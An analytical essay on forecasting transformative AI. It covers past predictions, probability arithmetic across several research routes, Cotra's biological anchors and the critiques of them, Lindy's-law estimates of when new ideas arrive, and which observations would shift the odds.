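*There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) predicted that machine learning could not be extended to cope with human dialogue, except in very restricted settings. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people held five-minute text conversations with a person and with GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to play a character, and picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time. The conversations could be about anything, so they were not restricted in the way Landgrebe and Smith meant, although they were short, and passing as human does not show that the model understood the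 other person.

In 2022, Gary Marcus listed five things he thought AI would not be able to do by 2029. Of these, converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check now looks within reach, but working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen still looks difficult.

Forecasts about mathematics were too cautious. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward, by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81 per cent or higher and another quarter at about 30 per cent or lower. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, came a year after the first report. On Metaculus' *When will AI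 solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035. That question requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so a proof that Alpöge guided may not settle it. Still, few of the forecasters can have expected AI to come this close in 2026.

Recent optimistic forecasts have been wrong more about dates than about direction. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AGI could come as early as 2026 (Fortune, 2025). By December 2026 models could prove famous theorems but not reliably carry out open-ended research. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would reach 85 per cent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 per cent, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Flaws in the test may partly explain the shortfall.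 Landgrebe and Smith describe an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82. If nobody could solve those problems honestly, the highest fair score on the 500-problem test would be about 84 per cent.

Famous failed forecasts are a biased sample, because people remember the most embarrassing ones. Surveys that record everybody's forecasts in advance are fairer. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. At least one forecast for 2026 soon looked cautious. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for predictions of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability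 by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, when AI could manage 1.5 hours at the start of the survey. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the rise that the median expert expected by December had already happened.

Forecasters' accuracy over one year does not show who is right about the longer term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found the two groups about equally accurate. Both groups can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about whether a system with those scores can do research.

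## Putting odds on several routes at once

Only one route has to succeed for transformative AI to arrive, so someone could think each route will probably fail and still expect transformative AI. How much having several routes raises the overall chance depends on whether they would fail for the same reasons.

Suppose five routes each have a 20 per cent chance of working by some date. If they are independent, meaning that the failure of one says nothing about the others, the chance that at least one works is

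1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 0.67, or 67 per cent.

If five routes each have a 20 per cent chance of working and all succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works is also 20 per cent. The true figure is probably somewhere between this and what it would be if the routes were independent. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of an obstacle that blocks every route, and that without it each route has an independent 40 per cent chance. Each route still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or 46 per cent. If one route then fails, the probability of the shared obstacle rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent, and each remaining route's chance falls from 20 to 15 per cent.

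These figures are the chances that each route would work, not that it would be the first to work. Only one route can be first, so chances of being first add up, and five routes with a 20 per cent chance each of being first would make transformative AI certain.

### Why routes tend to fail together

Nearly every route that trains a large network needs the same chips and electricity, so a long interruption in supply would delay them all. Byrnes's brain-like program, which he expects to need very little computing, would be an exception.

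Machine-checked rewards, AI feedback and automated search all work best with a pretrained language model, so all three could fail at once if pretraining turns out to be too weak a foundation. Counting them as three independent chances would therefore be a mistake. Routes can also depend on the same unsolved problem. A language model, a robot with a world model and an automated scientist would all benefit from retaining what they learn while in use, and all would suffer if nobody got this to work at scale.

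Researchers share assumptions too. Transformer notes that David Silver was Sutton's PhD student and adopted his conviction that intelligence comes from trial and error. If that conviction is wrong, Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab will probably both fail.

Competition for money works in the opposite direction. Language models attract most of the funding while they keep improving. If they stalled, some of that money would move elsewhere and improve the other routes' chances. This is already happening on a small scale. Transformer reports that OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures. World Labs raised $1 billion in 2026, and Silver's company raised a similar amount, while Unreasonable Labs, which combines language models with symbolic reasoning, raised $13.5 million. These sums are a poor guide to the odds. An investor who expects a hundredfold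 return on each success can profit even if 98 per cent of the bets fail, and a company can make money from robots or video without coming near transformative AI.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known attempt to spread probability over several hypotheses is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra asked how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford them. Nobody knew how many operations it would take, so she assigned probabilities to six guesses based on biology, which she called anchors.

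Three of them assume a network somewhat more powerful than the brain and differ in the "effective horizon", which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. The computing needed for training grows in proportion to the horizon, so a horizon of one day requires 1,440 times as many operations as a horizon of one minute.

| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Operations, roughly | Probability |
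|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes while growing up, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback within weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computing in animals' nervous systems since neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
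| None of these | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The probabilities add up to 100 per cent because the hypotheses are alternative answers to one question. Cotra used a wide range of operation counts for each hypothesis, but if the counts were exact, a developer who could afford 10³³ operations would have a 35 per cent chance of having enough, and one who could afford 10³⁵ would have a 65 per cent chance.

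She also adjusted the ranges because no one had yet built transformative AI. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, with about 10²³ operations. If that were enough, she reasoned, some company would probably have built transformative AI already. She therefore ruled out anything below that and reduced the probability of anything up to 10²⁷, which removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime hypothesis's range and 10 per cent of the short-horizon one's.

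Cotra thought someone could reasonably assign a 25 per cent chance that none of the anchors was high enough, but she could not see a case for 50 per cent. She assumed that if none was high enough, there would be no transformative AI this century, an assumption she called somewhat conservative.

The resulting forecast had a median of about 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15 to 35 per cent, mainly because she now thought that automating most AI research would be enough to qualify, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of science. Programming's plentiful data and quick feedback also made the short-horizon hypothesis more plausible.

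### What the anchors leave out

A count of operations is weak evidence about which method would work. Cotra treated a hypothesis as correct if any training run succeeded with roughly the amount of computing it specified, whatever the method. Her 20 per cent for the short horizon is therefore not the chance that text prediction would work, even though text prediction has a short horizon, because a brain-like program that needed 10³² operations would also count.

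In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky used this as a reason to reject the whole approach. The essay opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 projection of strong AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky did not trust the anchors, and he expected a change of method to make the calculation irrelevant. He also thought researchers would probably find something better than deep learning before the 2050s if deep learning would take that long to succeed. His argument relies on there being several routes, since transformative AI comes early if either deep learning or a replacement works early.

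David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in 2020, objected mainly to the report's "ecumenical" approach, which mixes the hypotheses together. In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, he pointed out that two bell-shaped estimates of the same quantity normally combine into a single one, with more weight on the more precise. If one estimate is 10³⁰ operations and another is 10³⁶, each with a standard deviation of three powers of ten, Roodman's method gives 10³³ with a standard deviation of 2.1 powers of ten. An equal mixture has the same centre but a standard deviation of 4.2. Roodman's method suits two noisy measurements of one thing, while Cotra's suits rival theories of which at most one is right. Her anchors look more like rival theories, since a genome and a lifetime of brain activity are measures of different things.

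Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compared the forecast with events and found that keeping only the middle anchor would barely have changed the result, because the high and low anchors roughly cancelled out. The large error was in how fast training methods would improve. Cotra had based that estimate mainly on one study of image recognition and had said it was the part she had researched least. Her forecast and a later model by Tom Davidson implied that effective computing, which counts both more chips and better methods, would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. A ten-billionfold increase takes 18 years at the slower rate and less than ten at the faster one. With the corrected figures, Davidson's median moves from 2043 to 2030.

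Every anchor relied on the same growth rate, so spreading probability over six of them gave no protection if that rate was wrong. A forecast that covers several routes has the same weakness if it uses one assumption about chips or research speed for all of them.

### How long a new idea might take

Many sceptics argue that transformative AI must be far away because language models can't become transformative. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Alexander accepted the premise for the sake of argument but disputed the conclusion. LeCun wants to replace language models but keep deep learning, and Marcus wants to add something to deep learning. So Alexander asked how long it might take to find another idea as important as the transformer, or as deep learning itself.

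He used a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. If the latest such idea is a years old, the chance that no comparable one arrives within t more years is

a/(a + t).

The rule follows from assuming that the present is equally likely to fall at any point between the last idea and the next. If a years have passed since the last idea and T years remain until the next, the fraction of the wait already over, a/(a + T), is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. T is greater than t whenever that fraction is less than a/(a + t), which has probability a/(a + t).

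The transformer was nine years old in 2026. The chance of no comparable idea within nine more years is 9/18, so the median wait is nine years. The chance of none within three years is 9/12, which leaves a 25 per cent chance that one arrives. Alexander points out that this is about as soon as many people who believe in language models expect them to succeed.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as comparable. The table applies the rule to four of the advances on his own list.

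| Latest comparable idea | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in writing before answering (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| RLHF and chatbots (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

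The last column gives Alexander's argument less support. The rule that gives a 25 per cent chance within three years also gives a 25 per cent chance of waiting more than 27 years. He replies that the real wait should be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly and AI is starting to help them. That is plausible, but it is a separate argument from the rule, and the remaining ideas may be harder to find.

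A comparable idea might also fail to supply what is missing. The transformer was a great advance but did nothing for lasting learning. If only half of such ideas would supply it, the chance within three years falls to about one in eight. Alternative routes raise the overall odds, but a route that needs two new ideas is less likely still, because both must arrive. If each independently has a 25 per cent chance of arriving within three years, the chance of having both is about 6 per cent.

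Alexander also assumes that laboratories could scale up a new idea almost at once. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he thinks developers spent most of that time building up computing power they now have. This argument is good for an idea that runs on existing chips and learns from existing data, but weaker for world models. The head of Odyssey, a company that builds them, told Transformer that today's versions are roughly equivalent to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019. They need far more data, ideally first-person video of ordinary tasks, and companies are paying people to film themselves doing housework. An agent that learns from real experiments would also have to wait for the experiments to run. If scaling up took five years again, the 25 per cent chance by 2029 would become 25 per cent by 2034.

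Finally, Alexander argues that laboratories will not risk a new approach while the old one keeps improving. If progress stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried existing proposals, and then a return to the old trend. He therefore thinks the best forecast simply extends the progress of language models. But a few months would be enough only if one of those proposals were right and nearly ready. His argument does show that "a new idea is necessary" doesn't imply "there is nothing to worry about for decades", but a delay of decades remains quite possible.

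### Odds that forecasters have given

Few forecasters publish separate odds for each route. The AAAI survey recorded doubts about current approaches but had no question about which others would work. Demis Hassabis comes closest. He puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50 per cent, and otherwise expects existing techniques to be enough with some further innovation. He had earlier named some candidates for the missing ideas in a January 2026 interview with Big Technology: continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of long contexts, and better long-term reasoning and planning.

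Even so, his forecasts for AGI have moved closer. In December 2025 he put it five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). By October he expected it within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. He uses AGI to mean a system with the brain's full range of cognitive abilities, which is more than Cotra's scenario requires.

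The two views are compatible only if existing techniques would work very quickly. Suppose existing techniques have a 50 per cent chance of being enough and, if they are, will certainly succeed within three years. If they are not, suppose one new idea is needed, with the 25 per cent chance that Alexander's rule gives, and that scaling it up takes no time. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 63 per cent. With two missing ideas it is 53 per cent. Existing techniques account for 50 percentage points of both totals.

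Hassabis has unusual knowledge of what his company is building, although Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports that he gave up daily management of Google DeepMind in August to become Alphabet's chief scientist. He also has a reason to sound urgent, since he acknowledged, according to Tom's Guide, that he partly wanted governments and economists to take the subject more seriously.

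Other forecasts mostly follow a single trend. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's original model used METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete to predict when an "automated coder" would arrive. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The update moved the forecast slightly earlier. Such a model works well if the current mixture of pretraining and reinforcement learning is enough, and it may still work if Alexander is right that new ideas continue old trends. It does not separately estimate the chance that coding improves while the rest of research does not.

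### What would move the odds

An observation should shift probability towards whichever hypothesis made it more likely. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the hypothesis is true / chance if it is false).

Cotra raised her probability that transformative AI arrives by 2036 from 15 to 35 per cent, which moved the odds from 0.18 to 0.54. An update of that size is right if the evidence and arguments since 2020 were three times as likely in a world where it arrives by then as in one where it doesn't.

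Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) says that OpenAI probably had not built GPT-5 on a much better pretrained model, and takes this as some evidence that the company expected more from reinforcement learning than from further pretraining. The evidence is indirect, since OpenAI may only have lacked the computing power for a larger model at the time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains that the organisation raised its estimate of that year's progress after AI began completing very large software tasks. Those tasks were easy to check, so the result favours machine-checked rewards but doesn't show that they will work where checking is hard.

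More decisive observations are easy to imagine:

| Observation | Route it would favour |
|---|---|
| A base model does original research with hardly any further training | Text prediction |
| More training on mathematics and code also improves work that no program can check | Machine-checked rewards |
| AI judges reliably pick the better of two research plans before anyone tries them | AI feedback |
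| An agent that starts without human data masters useful work outside games | Learning from experience |
| A robot with a learned world model plans long, unfamiliar jobs better than one built on a language model | World models |
| A program learns a new profession from about as much experience as a person needs | Brain-like designs |

Some evidence raises the total probability without favouring any one route. AI's new mathematical proofs, for example, made both text prediction and machine-checked rewards look more promising. If AI agents began inventing training methods as good as the best human ones, every route would become more likely, because the agents could work on whichever ideas were missing.

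Hassabis has proposed a test of whether AI can produce such ideas. As Exame describes it, the test is whether an AI that knew only what people knew by 1901 could reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Success would be strong evidence that learning from existing text can lead to new concepts, provided no later physics had leaked into the training data. Failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1901 than today's models learn from, and a model trained on so little might be too weak to do any physics.
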